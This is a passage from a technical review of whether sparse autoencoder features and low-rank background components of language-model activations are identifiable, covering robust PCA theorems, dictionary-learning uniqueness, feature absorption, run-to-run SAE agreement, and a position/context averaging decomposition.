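where μ is again the overlap between T and Ω_D, and N is the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens and a background of rank one, S can have at most 500 nonzero entries. The feature with 100 entries is now allowed, but only five such features fit. That is half an active feature per token, while SAEs for language models typically use tens or hundreds.

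These theorems cover the worst case, and the program does better on random data. In one simulation with 105 channels, 210 features and 420 tokens, Mardani and Mateos recovered both parts exactly at rank 25 with about 1,120 nonzero entries, or 2.7 per token. They also varied the number of channels while keeping the rank at 10 and about 10.5 active features per token:

| Features per channel | Relative error in S | Nonzero entries found (true number 4,410) |
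|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 | 4,419 |
| 2 | 0.00006 | 4,407 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 9,365 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 14,690 |

A dictionary of 16,384 directions for Gemma-2-2B has about seven features per channel, more than the five in the table's last row. But far fewer features are active relative to the number of channels: 50 active features equal only 2% of Gemma's channel count, while the 10.5 in that row equal a quarter of its 42 channels. The failure in that row is therefore a reason to be cautious about crowding, but it doesn't predict what will happen in language models.

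For their results on random matrices, they also assume that D is built from separate blocks, so that each feature uses only the channels in its own block. Superposition breaks this assumption. They bound γ_R(U) by L's concentration on single channels times a number η, which is 1 if each feature uses one channel and √n₁ if it spreads evenly over all n₁ channels. They use separate blocks to keep η small. For a feature spread evenly over 2,304 channels, η is 48 and L's concentration is at least √(r/2,304), so the bound is at least √r. This is uninformative, because γ_R(U) never exceeds 1.

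### A persistent feature can go to either part

Consider a feature with a unit direction and strength a on m tokens. Assume it is isolated, meaning that neither its direction nor its pattern over tokens overlaps with anything else in the data. As sparse code, it adds m entries of size a, which cost λam. As background, it adds a rank-one matrix whose only singular value is a√m, so it costs a√m. Background is cheaper when

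a√m < λam, or m > 1/λ²

At λ = 0.05, the two penalties are equal for a feature active on 400 tokens. For a feature active on 100 tokens, the penalty is 5a as code and 10a as background, so the program keeps it in the code. At 900 tokens the penalties are 45a and 30a, so the program moves it to the background. Neither the feature's strength a nor what it represents affects which penalty is smaller. If a persistent topic has its own direction in the dictionary, its classification depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

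In the legal text example, suppose the dictionary contains unit directions for both the topic, (1, 0, 0), and the name, (0, 1, 1)/√2. The program gives the intended split when λ is between 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 and √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. Below this range, the topic moves into the code as three entries, and above it, at least part of the name moves into L. If the dictionary contains only the name, any positive λ below 0.82 works. Knowing the dictionary therefore breaks the tie that made principal component pursuit fail on this example.

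When a feature's strength varies, the program can divide the feature between the two parts. Suppose an isolated feature has strength 1 on 900 tokens and strength 5 on another 10, again with λ = 0.05. The optimal split caps the strength in L at about 1.52, so L receives the full strength on the 900 tokens and 1.52 on each of the 10, where the code receives the remaining 3.48. Someone reading the code would see a rare event, although the network may represent a single feature that is always present and sometimes strong.

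The weight λ recommended for robust PCA is too small for a single document's topic to qualify as background. For 512,000 tokens, the recommended λ is about 0.0014, which puts the break-even point at 512,000 tokens, so even a feature active on every token would only just qualify. For the topic of a 512-token document to qualify, λ must exceed 0.044.

The recovery theorem does not allow such a λ. Rambhatla and colleagues require λ to be below 1/√s. This keeps true events in the sparse code, because a feature active on m tokens has at most s entries and so never reaches the break-even point. But with 50 active features on each of 1,000 tokens, s is 50,000 and λ must be below 0.0045. The break-even point is then at least 50,000 tokens, so a topic with its own dictionary direction goes into the code even if it is active on all 1,000. Keeping the topic in the background would require λ > 1/√1,000,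 which the theorem allows only if there is less than one active feature per token on average.

### Correlated, co-occurring and overlapping features

The remaining assumptions concern the features themselves, and most of the evidence about them comes from dictionaries learned by SAEs. Nelson and colleagues measured how closely such a dictionary preserves lengths on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per token, on the model's 768 channels. For each token, they took the 80 latents with the largest encoder outputs and computed the eigenvalues of the matrix of overlaps between their directions. These eigenvalues would all be 1 if the directions were orthogonal. Their average squared deviation from 1 was 0.183, compared with about 0.10 for SAEs trained on synthetic data with random directions. This corresponds to a typical overlap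 of about 0.048 between two of the 80 latents, compared with 0.036 for the synthetic data.

Features that are active together are thus somewhat more alike than expected by chance. This measurement is an average, while δ_k depends on the worst combination of features. Mardani and Mateos derive a cruder guarantee for the case without any background, which requires k < (1 + 1/θ)/2. For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, this allows at most 15 active features, while the SAEs used 40.

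Nelson and colleagues point out that standard SAEs also tend to learn pairs of nearly opposite directions, because the codes can't be negative. An exactly opposite pair makes δ₂ equal to 1, since equal amounts of the two cancel. These pairs come from the design of the SAE, and allowing negative codes lets one direction replace each pair.

Whether the network's own features are nearly orthogonal is harder to establish. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with and without a penalty on overlaps between features. Overlaps were largest without the penalty, and they concluded that features do not become orthogonal on their own. They then fine-tuned the model around each SAE. Accuracy on school-level maths problems did not change significantly. When they swapped one first name for another inside the SAE,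 the new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. A model can therefore work with less correlated features, but these results come from adapted models and don't establish whether the original model's features are nearly orthogonal.

By contrast, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard SAEs trained on vision models learn directions whose overlaps are mostly very close to zero. The paper attributes this to a bias of the method, because an SAE that selects its latents one after another learned directions that overlap more. Low overlap between the directions an SAE learns is therefore weak evidence that the network's own feature directions overlap little.

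Correlation matters here for another reason, which is that it can create a low-rank part by itself. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs on synthetic dictionaries in which each direction mixes an independent vector u_j with a shared vector v:

d_j ∝ √(1 − ρ) u_j + √ρ v

With 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions and 16 active features, all the methods worked well at ρ = 0, but standard SAEs became severely unstable at ρ = 0.9. Up to normalisation, DS is a sparse combination of the vectors u_j plus a rank-one matrix along v, whose strength on each token is proportional to the sum of that token's code. The same activations can therefore be described as correlated features with no background or as uncorrelated features with a rank-one background, and choosing between these descriptions requires knowing D.

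In other fields this can be an advantage. Rambhatla, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Dictionary-Based Generalization of Robust PCA with Applications to Target Localization*, looked for target materials in images that record hundreds of wavelengths per pixel. Different materials have very similar spectra, so L could capture what the spectra share while DS located the target. The researchers knew the target's spectrum in advance, and their dictionaries in this application had no more columns than rows.

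Co-occurrence lowers the break-even point. Suppose q features with orthogonal directions are always active on the same m tokens, with equal strength a. Their penalty is λaqm as code, but only a√(qm) as background, where they form a single rank-one matrix. They move to the background once qm exceeds 1/λ². At λ = 0.05, a single feature must be active on more than 400 tokens to move, but twenty features that always appear together need just over 20. A stock phrase that activates the same group of features each time could therefore end up in the background although it is rare. Mardani and Mateos avoid such patterns in their random model by placing the nonzero entries of S uniformly at random, but features in language are not distributed this way.

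Features inside the background subspace threaten uniqueness most directly, but the theorem also limits partial overlap. Its inequalities imply √2 kγ_R(U)² < 1, so at k = 100 no feature may have more than about 8% of its length inside L's directions. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has about that share of its length inside a subspace of rank 16, and some of 16,384 random directions will have more. A feature for judges may well overlap with a legal topic more than a random direction would. Nelson et al. and Miller et al. measured overlaps between latents, not between latents and a background subspace, so their results don't determine γ_R(U) for language models.

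### Dense and sparse coding of a single token

If the background directions are known too, the problem can be solved one token at a time. Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards improving discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding*, write a signal as

y = Ax + Bu

For a language model, y would be one token's activation, the columns of A would span the background directions, and B would be the feature dictionary. The vector x can be dense, while u has at most s nonzero entries, so s is now the maximum number of features active on one token. If A has linearly dependent columns, different vectors x can give the same Ax, so the uniqueness results cover only x orthogonal to the null space of A.

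If the active features are known, the solution is unique when their directions are linearly independent and the smallest angle between their span and the span of A is greater than zero. If the active features are unknown, the angle condition must hold for the true set combined with every other set of up to s features, and any 2s columns of B must be linearly independent.

"Okafor" shows why rival sets matter. Let A be the topic direction (1, 0, 0), and let B contain the feature directions (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Each feature makes a positive angle with the topic, so the split would be unique if B contained only one of them. With both in B, the activation (1, 1, 1) could be the topic plus the first feature, or the second feature with no topic. Uniqueness fails because the two features span a plane that contains the topic direction, which makes the smallest angle zero. Both splits use one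 active feature, so we can't choose between them by sparsity.

Tasissa and colleagues also give a simple sufficient condition for uniqueness when the active features are known. Let μ be the largest overlap between a vector in an orthonormal basis for the span of A, which has dimension r, and a vector in an orthonormal basis for the span of the active features. The solution is unique if s < 1/(√r μ). With ten background directions and μ = 0.02, this allows 15 active features. The bound is loose, because summing the squared overlaps instead gives s < 1/(rμ²), which allows almost 250. Neither condition holds if an active feature lies inside the background.

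They find the two parts by minimising ‖Ax‖² + ‖u‖₁ subject to y = Ax + Bu. They prove that this recovers both with high probability for random A and B, if there are enough measurements and the columns of A and B are nearly orthogonal. In simulations with 100 columns in B, recovery became less reliable as they increased the number of columns in A from a tenth to half of the number of measurements, because the spans of A and B then overlap more.

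The squared penalty also sorts shared directions differently from the nuclear norm. If one unit direction appears in both A and B, the program puts the first 0.5 units of its strength into the background and anything above that into the code as a feature, regardless of how many tokens the activity lasts.

The dense part doesn't always act as background, either. Tasissa and colleagues trained an autoencoder of this type on images of handwritten digits, with 25 dense and 375 sparse columns. Dense columns made up 28% of the 50 columns most important for reconstruction, but none of the 50 most important for a classifier trained afterwards. In a version with 200 columns of each kind, trained jointly with the classifier, 84% of the columns most important for classification were dense.

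They also found that a purely sparse model can develop a dense part without being designed to. When they trained sparse-coding networks to remove noise from photographs and let each filter learn its own threshold, a few filters learned low thresholds and produced dense outputs. Most of the others stayed sparse, and the rest were never active.

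## Can the feature directions be learned at the same time?

The engineers at Internet2 knew the route of every traffic flow, so they could write down the dictionary before looking for anomalies. For a language model, we have to learn D from the same activations as the codes. If we leave out L for now, this is sparse dictionary learning, where we are given X and have to find a dictionary D and codes S such that X = DS and each token has at most k active features.

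Two ambiguities remain however much data there is. One can list the features in any order, and one can double a direction while halving its strengths. If P is a permutation matrix and C is an invertible diagonal matrix, then

DS = (DC⁻¹Pᵀ)(PCS)

so both pairs fit equally well. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, therefore call a sparse coding unique if every other one differs from it only in order and scale. SAEs usually fix the scale by giving each direction length one, and codes that can't be negative fix the sign. The order stays arbitrary, so anyone comparing two SAEs must first match up their latents.

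### When the codes determine the dictionary

Uniqueness is easy to see if only one feature is active on each token. The activations then lie on lines through the origin, one per feature, and any one token on a line gives that feature's direction. With two active features per token, the tokens with features 1 and 2 span a plane, and the tokens with features 2 and 3 span another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 2.

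The general theorems extend this idea to k active features. Call the features that are active together on a token its active set. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved that D and S are unique, up to order and scale, if the data contain a collection of active sets for which these conditions hold:

- Any 2k columns of D are linearly independent, which is known as the spark condition.
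- For every feature, the active sets that contain it have no other feature in common.
- Every feature belongs to the same number of active sets.
- Each active set occurs on many tokens, with strengths varied enough that any k of its codes are linearly independent.

The error in the recovered dictionary grows at most in proportion to the noise. Hillar and Sommer required tokens from every possible active set, but Garfinkle and Hillar require only as many active sets as there are features. For example, if the features are arranged in a circle, the active sets can be all the runs of k neighbours.

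The theorem still requires an enormous number of tokens. For K features with k active per token, it requires K(k − 1)·C(K, k) + K tokens, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from K. With 4,096 features and 40 active per token, that is about 5 × 10¹⁰¹. The number is this large because tokens that share one active set could be spread over all C(K, k) possible active sets in a rival dictionary, and the proof needs at least k of those tokens to fall in the same one. Far fewer tokens may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this.

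Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so the size of the dictionary is a guess. Garfinkle and Hillar show that a dictionary with too many columns still contains some of the correct feature directions. In the circular arrangement with 4,096 features and k = 40, one surplus column reduces the guaranteed number of correct directions to 4,057. That number falls to one with 105 surplus columns and to zero with 106.

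These theorems imply that any dictionary of the right size that reconstructs the data with k-sparse codes must be the true one, but they don't provide a way to find it. Training an SAE is a non-convex problem, so it may end at a solution that reconstructs the data less well.

### Conditions for two autoencoders to agree

Even a known dictionary may not determine the codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary that contains two perpendicular directions and two different linear combinations of them. Every point in that plane can be written as a combination of either pair.

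Restricted isometry rules out such dictionaries, but checking it for every combination of latents is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur in the data. Their theorem compares two SAEs with the same number of latents and rests on four main assumptions:

- Isometry: the restricted isometry bounds hold, with some δ < 1, for every code that uses only latents from two active sets that occur in the data.
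- Richness: for every latent, there are two active sets that share only that latent.
- Diversity: within each active set, the strengths spread over a region of positive volume and do not all lie on a thin surface.
- Small error: no activation is longer than B, and neither SAE's reconstruction is ever off by more than a small distance ε.

Under these assumptions one can reorder the second SAE's latents, and flip some of their signs, so that matching directions differ by at most 2ρ and the two codes of any activation differ by at most

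2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k ρ(B + ε)/(1 − δ)

where

ρ = (1 + 2/α) · 2√k ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

The number ζ measures how diverse the strengths are. Both bounds shrink to zero with ε. The proof is a noisy version of the argument with planes. Each active set of one SAE spans nearly the same subspace as some active set of the other. We can then find a latent's partner in the other SAE from pairs of active sets that share only that latent.

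Nelson and colleagues found a gap in the published proof while formalising it in the proof checker Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They had assumed that each active set has k sufficiently different codes, but the argument requires k such codes that also share an active set in the other SAE. The stronger diversity assumption above closes this gap. Lean checks the main argument, but not the step that derives the k codes from this assumption.

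The theorem applies only if ρ ≤ √(1 − δ)/4. At k = 40, this limits ε to about 0.7% of B, even for orthogonal latents and the most diverse codes possible. Nelson and colleagues scaled their activations to length one, and their standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166, so its error was typically about 41% of an activation's length. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for this SAE, though it shows what agreement depends on.

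They propose three changes to training. AbsTopK keeps the k strengths with the largest absolute values, so codes can have negative entries. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty on departures from isometry, and iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. The table shows how well separately trained copies with 4,096 latents and k = 40 agreed. Active-set overlap is the number of latents active in both copies divided by the number active in either. Direction similarity is the average cosine between matched directions.

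| Version | Synthetic: active-set overlap | Synthetic: direction similarity | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: active-set overlap | Pythia: direction similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On synthetic data with random directions, the multistep encoder made agreement almost perfect. Its squared error of 0.001 corresponds to an error of about 3% of an activation's length. This is still above the theorem's limit, so the limit is probably much stricter than necessary. On Pythia, the same encoder had the lowest error but also the lowest agreement. AbsTopK had the highest agreement, with roughly 31 of 40 active latents shared on a typical token, compared with 23 for TopK.

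Nelson and colleagues think most of the remaining disagreement comes from optimisation, although they add that the SAEs may be too small. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations are not sparse combinations of a few thousand directions, for instance because they contain a background part. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why activations might contain a sparse code

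Dictionary learning assumes that activations are a linear function of sparse features. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training would produce such activations. In their model, hidden variables z generate the input through an invertible function, and the label probabilities depend on z only through a linear measurement A*z. A network learns to predict the labels from the input.

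They prove that if the representation has at least as many dimensions as the measurement, every optimal network has activations of the form Az + ν, where ν does not affect the output. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear in z. If z has at most k nonzero entries and every set of 2k columns of A* is linearly independent, then A has the same property, so z is the only k-sparse code that produces Az. They also give conditions under which each neuron represents exactly one variable, but these conditions require as many neurons as variables, which rules out superposition.

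Unlike the SAE setting, this one assumes that true hidden variables exist, that the network learns from labels, and that training reaches the global optimum. The theorem also recovers z for a given A, whereas an SAE has to learn the directions as well. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, unsupervised dictionary learning reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active at a time, and did worse as more became active.

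The term ν matters for additive decomposition because it can be any function of z, including a dense one. Zhou and Klindt remove it by projecting the activations onto the directions that the output weights use. This is possible at the last layer of a classifier, but in the middle of a language model many later layers take input from the residual stream, so no single set of output weights determines which part to discard.

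### How much separately trained autoencoders agree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared between SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30% between SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no partner in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so interpretability doesn't indicate that another run would find the same latent.

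In more recent measurements, the share of latents that match between runs depends heavily on the size and type of SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of latents in SAEs with 512 latents, 87.0% in those with 4,096 and 54.5% in those with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes agreement as often below 50%, with frequent and clear features the most stable.

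In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. With more training, the unstable share levelled off, and it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

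The type of sparsity also affected stability. In SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on the sum of strengths, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% to 86% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, explained 90% of the variance, the same as a TopK SAE with 80 active latents, and 4% of their latents were unstable, compared with 12% for the TopK SAE.

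Some of these figures may overstate agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose, each trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order, so they tested only the effect of the starting weights. Sharing the starting weights is a bigger problem, and *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of archetypal SAEs, which restrict the directions they can learn, to runs that did so.

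Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents matter less than the stable ones. Removing unstable latents changed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions only slightly, even when four times as many were removed as stable ones to make up for the unstable latents' lower frequency. The individual directions of the unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, but they concentrated in a subspace that was similar from run to run, so these latents were not just noise.

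Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a synthetic test, with 80 features in general directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The spark condition fails here because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Several sets of directions can therefore describe the plane, and each run learns one of them. In GPT-2, the unstable directions spanned a much larger subspace, with an effective rank of about 60% of the model's dimension, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism accounts for every unstable latent.

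### Feature absorption

Agreement between runs would not prove that an SAE had found the right features, because the sparsest dictionary may be the wrong one. Suppose a network represents "Asia" and "India" by perpendicular unit vectors a and b. India is in Asia, so a token about India has the activation a + b, while a token about Japan has the activation a.

The intended dictionary contains a and b, and needs two active latents for India. A dictionary with a and a + b reconstructs every token just as well, but needs only one active latent for India. Its "Asia" latent is active for Japan, Vietnam and Nepal but not for India, because the India latent has absorbed the Asia feature.

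Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that a sparsity penalty favours it. Let the India latent have direction b + δa, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On a token about India, the India latent has strength 1 and the Asia latent needs only 1 − δ. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average sum of strengths is

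p(India)·(2 − δ) + p(rest of Asia)

If 5% of tokens are about India and 20% are about the rest of Asia, the penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Training therefore pushes δ towards 1.

This proof does not account for the direction a + b being longer than b. The loss used for Claude 3 Sonnet multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, which reduces the advantage of absorption but does not remove it. The penalty for a token about India then falls from 2 before absorption to √2 ≈ 1.41 after it. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their k places for another latent.

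The uniqueness theorems do not rule out absorption because the intended features violate their conditions. Every active set that contains India also contains Asia, so no two of these sets share only India. The data determine the plane spanned by a and b, and the tokens about Japan determine a, but b could be any other direction in the plane. The absorbed dictionary can satisfy the richness condition because its India latent is active without the Asia latent. Two training runs could therefore learn the same latents and both misrepresent Asia.

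In small simulations, Chanin and colleagues found that absorption was only partial when the strength of the general feature varied. The general latent then stayed weakly active alongside the specific one, correcting the reconstruction. Partial absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, so absorption does not require a strict hierarchy.

They looked for absorption in real models by asking them which letter a word starts with. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" was inactive on the word "short". A latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier learned for "starts with S". But the "short" latent was about five times as strong as the "starts with S" latent usually was, so it supplied a similar amount of the "S" direction.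 Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the "S" component from the latent before ablating it.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so a larger dictionary does not solve the problem.

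### Adding an unknown low-rank part

The full model X = L + DS has a further ambiguity if L, D and S are all unknown. Let the columns of U be r directions that span L. For any matrix B with r rows and one column per feature,

L + DS = (L − UBS) + (D + UB)S

The right-hand side has the same codes, and its background still lies in the span of U, so the background's rank is at most r. Each feature direction can therefore contain any amount of any background direction. With 16,384 features and a background of rank 10, this leaves 163,840 numbers undetermined, and more text does not reduce that count. In the legal text, the name "Okafor" could have the direction (5, 1, 1) instead of (0, 1, 1) if the topic had strength −4 on that token.

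Entire features can also move between the sparse part and L. A feature's contribution to X is one direction multiplied by a row of strengths, so it has rank one. If that direction lies in the span of U, moving the feature into L makes S sparser without raising the rank of L. Conversely, any part of L along a single direction can become a feature that is active on most tokens.

A method that fixes the rank of L and rewards sparse codes will therefore use L to remove as many entries from S as possible. L tends to absorb features that are active on many tokens, as it does with a known dictionary, and also groups of features that share a small subspace. In Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic data, a rank-two background could replace all 20 features in the plane.

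Penalties can select one of the alternatives above, but it may not match the network. Suppose L has a fixed rank and no other penalty, and the loss multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, as for Claude 3 Sonnet. The penalty is then lowest when every feature direction is orthogonal to the background. This gives (0, 1, 1) for the name, as intended. But if the network's feature for judges overlaps with its legal topic, minimizing the penalty moves that overlap from the feature into L.

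If U were known, part of the problem would reduce to ordinary dictionary learning. Projecting the activations onto the space orthogonal to U removes L and leaves a projected dictionary multiplied by S. If that dictionary meets Garfinkle and Hillar's conditions, the data determine the codes and the part of each feature direction that lies outside the background. The projection also removes any features that lie entirely inside the background.

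No published theorem seems to guarantee recovery when L, D and S are all unknown and D has more columns than rows. Mardani and Mateos assume D is known, and Garfinkle and Hillar do not include L. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) covers noise-free data with fewer features than dimensions, where the data have low rank because the dictionary is small, not because of a separate background.

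A theorem for the joint problem would need an assumption about how the background varies over tokens, because limiting its rank is not enough. The bias of an ordinary SAE satisfies such an assumption because it is the same on every token, so it cannot compensate for changes in the feature directions. A topic that is constant within each document would work similarly. The alternative background L − UBS changes whenever a feature becomes active or inactive, so if features do this independently within documents, only B = 0 keeps it constant. But if the network's topic signal changes from word to word, assuming that it is constant within each document forces those changes into the features or the error.

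## What does averaging over positions and documents separate?

A limit on the rank of L leaves the feature directions ambiguous, but an assumption about how L varies over tokens can settle them. Song and Zhong use a simple assumption of this kind: the background depends only on a token's position and on the text it belongs to. They take C texts of T tokens each and write the activation of token t in text c, at a given layer, as

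h_(c,t) = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_(c,t)

where

- μ is the average of all the activations,
- pos_t is the average at position t over all texts, minus μ,
- ctx_c is the average of text c over all its positions, minus μ, and
- resid_(c,t) is whatever remains.

In the general model, the first three terms make up L, while DS and E together make up the residual.

Two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) uses the same arithmetic. To compare fertilisers in several fields, a statistician computes the average yield for each fertiliser and for each field, then subtracts the overall average from each. Here the factors are position and text, and the measured value is an activation vector. Each position occurs only once in each text, so the residual mixes interactions (effects that depend on position and text jointly) with everything else that happens at that token.

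The split into four terms is unique because the vectors pos_t must add up to zero over positions, the vectors ctx_c must add up to zero over texts, and the residual must add up to zero both ways. These constraints also make the terms orthogonal as patterns over tokens, so their squared sizes add up to that of the activations. But all this is equally true of an array of random numbers. To show that the terms reflect something about the network, we need properties that the definition doesn't guarantee, such as a low-rank positional term or a change in the output when someone alters that term.

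### How events leak into the averages

Suppose we compare "Judge Okafor ruled" with a second three-token text whose activations are all zero. Averaging puts 1/6 of the name's contribution into μ, 1/3 into the second position and 1/6 into the context of the legal text, which leaves only 1/3 in the residual. In general, an event of strength a on a single token keeps

a(1 − 1/C)(1 − 1/T)

in that token's residual. Collecting more texts shrinks the leaks into μ and the positional part. It doesn't shrink the leak into the context part, which depends on the length of the text.

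In a set of many 128-token documents, a single event of strength 10 adds 10/128, or about 0.078, to its document's mean. Subtracting that mean leaves 9.922 on the event's token and −0.078 on each of the other 127. The sparse code now has 128 nonzero entries instead of one, and 127 of them are negative, which an ordinary SAE's codes can't be.

These entries are small enough for a threshold to remove, but the leak into the mean grows each time the event recurs. An event of strength 10 on 13 of the 128 tokens adds 1.02 to the mean, about as much as a topic with the same direction and strength 1 on every token. If the activations contained no background, ctx_c would be the dictionary multiplied by the difference between the document's average code and the overall average code. Documents about the same subject would still have similar context vectors, because they use similar words.

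Chance also contributes to a document's mean. The squared length of the mean is the average dot product over all pairs of the document's tokens, including each token paired with itself. If the tokens were independent, only the self-pairs would contribute on average, and the mean of T tokens would typically have 1/√T of the length of a centred activation, which is 8.8% for 128 tokens and 4.4% for 512. Real tokens are correlated. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found that these correlations last longer in deeper layers, mainly because of persistent features. Document means should therefore pick up more of these features in deeper layers.

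Another problem is that ctx_c depends on tokens the network has not yet processed. GPT-2 and similar models process text from left to right, so the activation at token 10 can't depend on token 100, but the document's mean does. The first token is the extreme case. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, ran eight prompts through Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which both begin every text with the same start token. That token's activation was identical across all eight prompts at every layer they measured. The averaging formula would still add a different ctx_c to each text, and the residual would have to be exactly −ctx_c to cancel it. Song and Zhong leave out the first token because it attracts so much attention that it distorts the measurements. Other early tokens have the same problem to a lesser degree.

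### The positional part in trained models

Song and Zhong measured the parts in four pretrained models, using 6,400 texts and averaging the results over layers:

| Model | Source of texts | Estimated rank of positional part | Relative norm | Overlap with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenWebText | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.051 |
| BERT | OpenWebText | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.046 |
| BLOOM | OpenWebText | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.158 |
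| Llama 2 | OpenWebText | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.190 |
| Llama 2 | GitHub | 8.7 | 0.21 | 0.189 |
| Llama 2 | WikiText | 8.7 | 0.07 | 0.316 |

The estimated rank is the number of singular values that stand out from noise. With about 500 positions, the rank could be in the hundreds, so a value near ten is low. The relative norm is the largest singular value of the positional part divided by that of the centred activations. This ratio compares only the strongest direction in each, so GPT-2's 0.84 does not mean that position accounts for 84% of the variance.

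Much of the difference in relative norm probably comes from how the models encode position. GPT-2 and BERT add a learned position vector to each token's starting vector. In GPT-2 the relative norm is 1.00 at that point, 0.97 after eight layers, and 0.08 after the last. Llama 2 uses rotary encoding, which rotates vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on position and adds nothing directly to the residual stream. BLOOM lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens.

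The overlap is the cosine between positional and context vectors. Song and Zhong put the random baseline at about 0.1, so the two parts are nearly orthogonal in GPT-2 and BERT but not in Llama 2. They describe the measure as an average in one place and as a maximum in another, which makes the baseline hard to interpret. The overlap also varies a lot across layers. For Llama 2 on OpenWebText, the standard deviation across layers is 0.24, which is larger than the mean, so the overlap must be far above the mean in some layers.

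The estimated rank can also mislead. Stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, gives little weight to weak directions. On OpenWebText it is about 1.9 in most layers of GPT-2, but between 1.00 and 1.05 in layers 1 to 11 of Llama 2. Llama 2's positional part therefore lies almost entirely along one direction in those layers, and its relative norm hardly changes across them. A few very large activations near the start of each text could produce the same pattern, and Song and Zhong's measurements don't rule this out.

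The context vectors form clusters. In GPT-2, the context vectors for stretches of text from the same document have an average cosine of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for stretches from different documents. The gap is much smaller for Llama 2 on WikiText, where the averages are 0.60 and 0.47. Clusters alone can't show that the network has a separate topic signal, since shared vocabulary would also produce them.

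The evidence for the positional part is better. The positional vectors often trace a spiral when plotted along their two leading principal components, and the cosine between two of them changes gradually as the positions change. Song and Zhong applied a cosine transform, which describes a pattern as a sum of waves, to the matrix of these cosines. In GPT-2, waves among the ten lowest frequencies accounted for 99.7% of the matrix's squared size. When they gave BLOOM texts made of random tokens, the estimated rank was 10.4 and the low frequencies still accounted for 95.6%. Random tokens have no topic or grammar, and no word is more likely at one position than another, so the pattern must come from the model.

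The positional part is not always smooth. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers of five to ten digits. It was over 99% accurate on those lengths, but between 8% and 33% accurate on numbers with one to four digits. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of the positional part's squared size. Song and Zhong believe that this lack of smoothness limits performance on new lengths, although they did not test this by making the positional part smoother. The positional part may be jagged simply because averaging cannot separate position from content that is tied to position. The plus sign always comes after five to ten digits, so the average at a given position partly reflects which symbols tend to appear there.

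### What smoothness and incoherence imply

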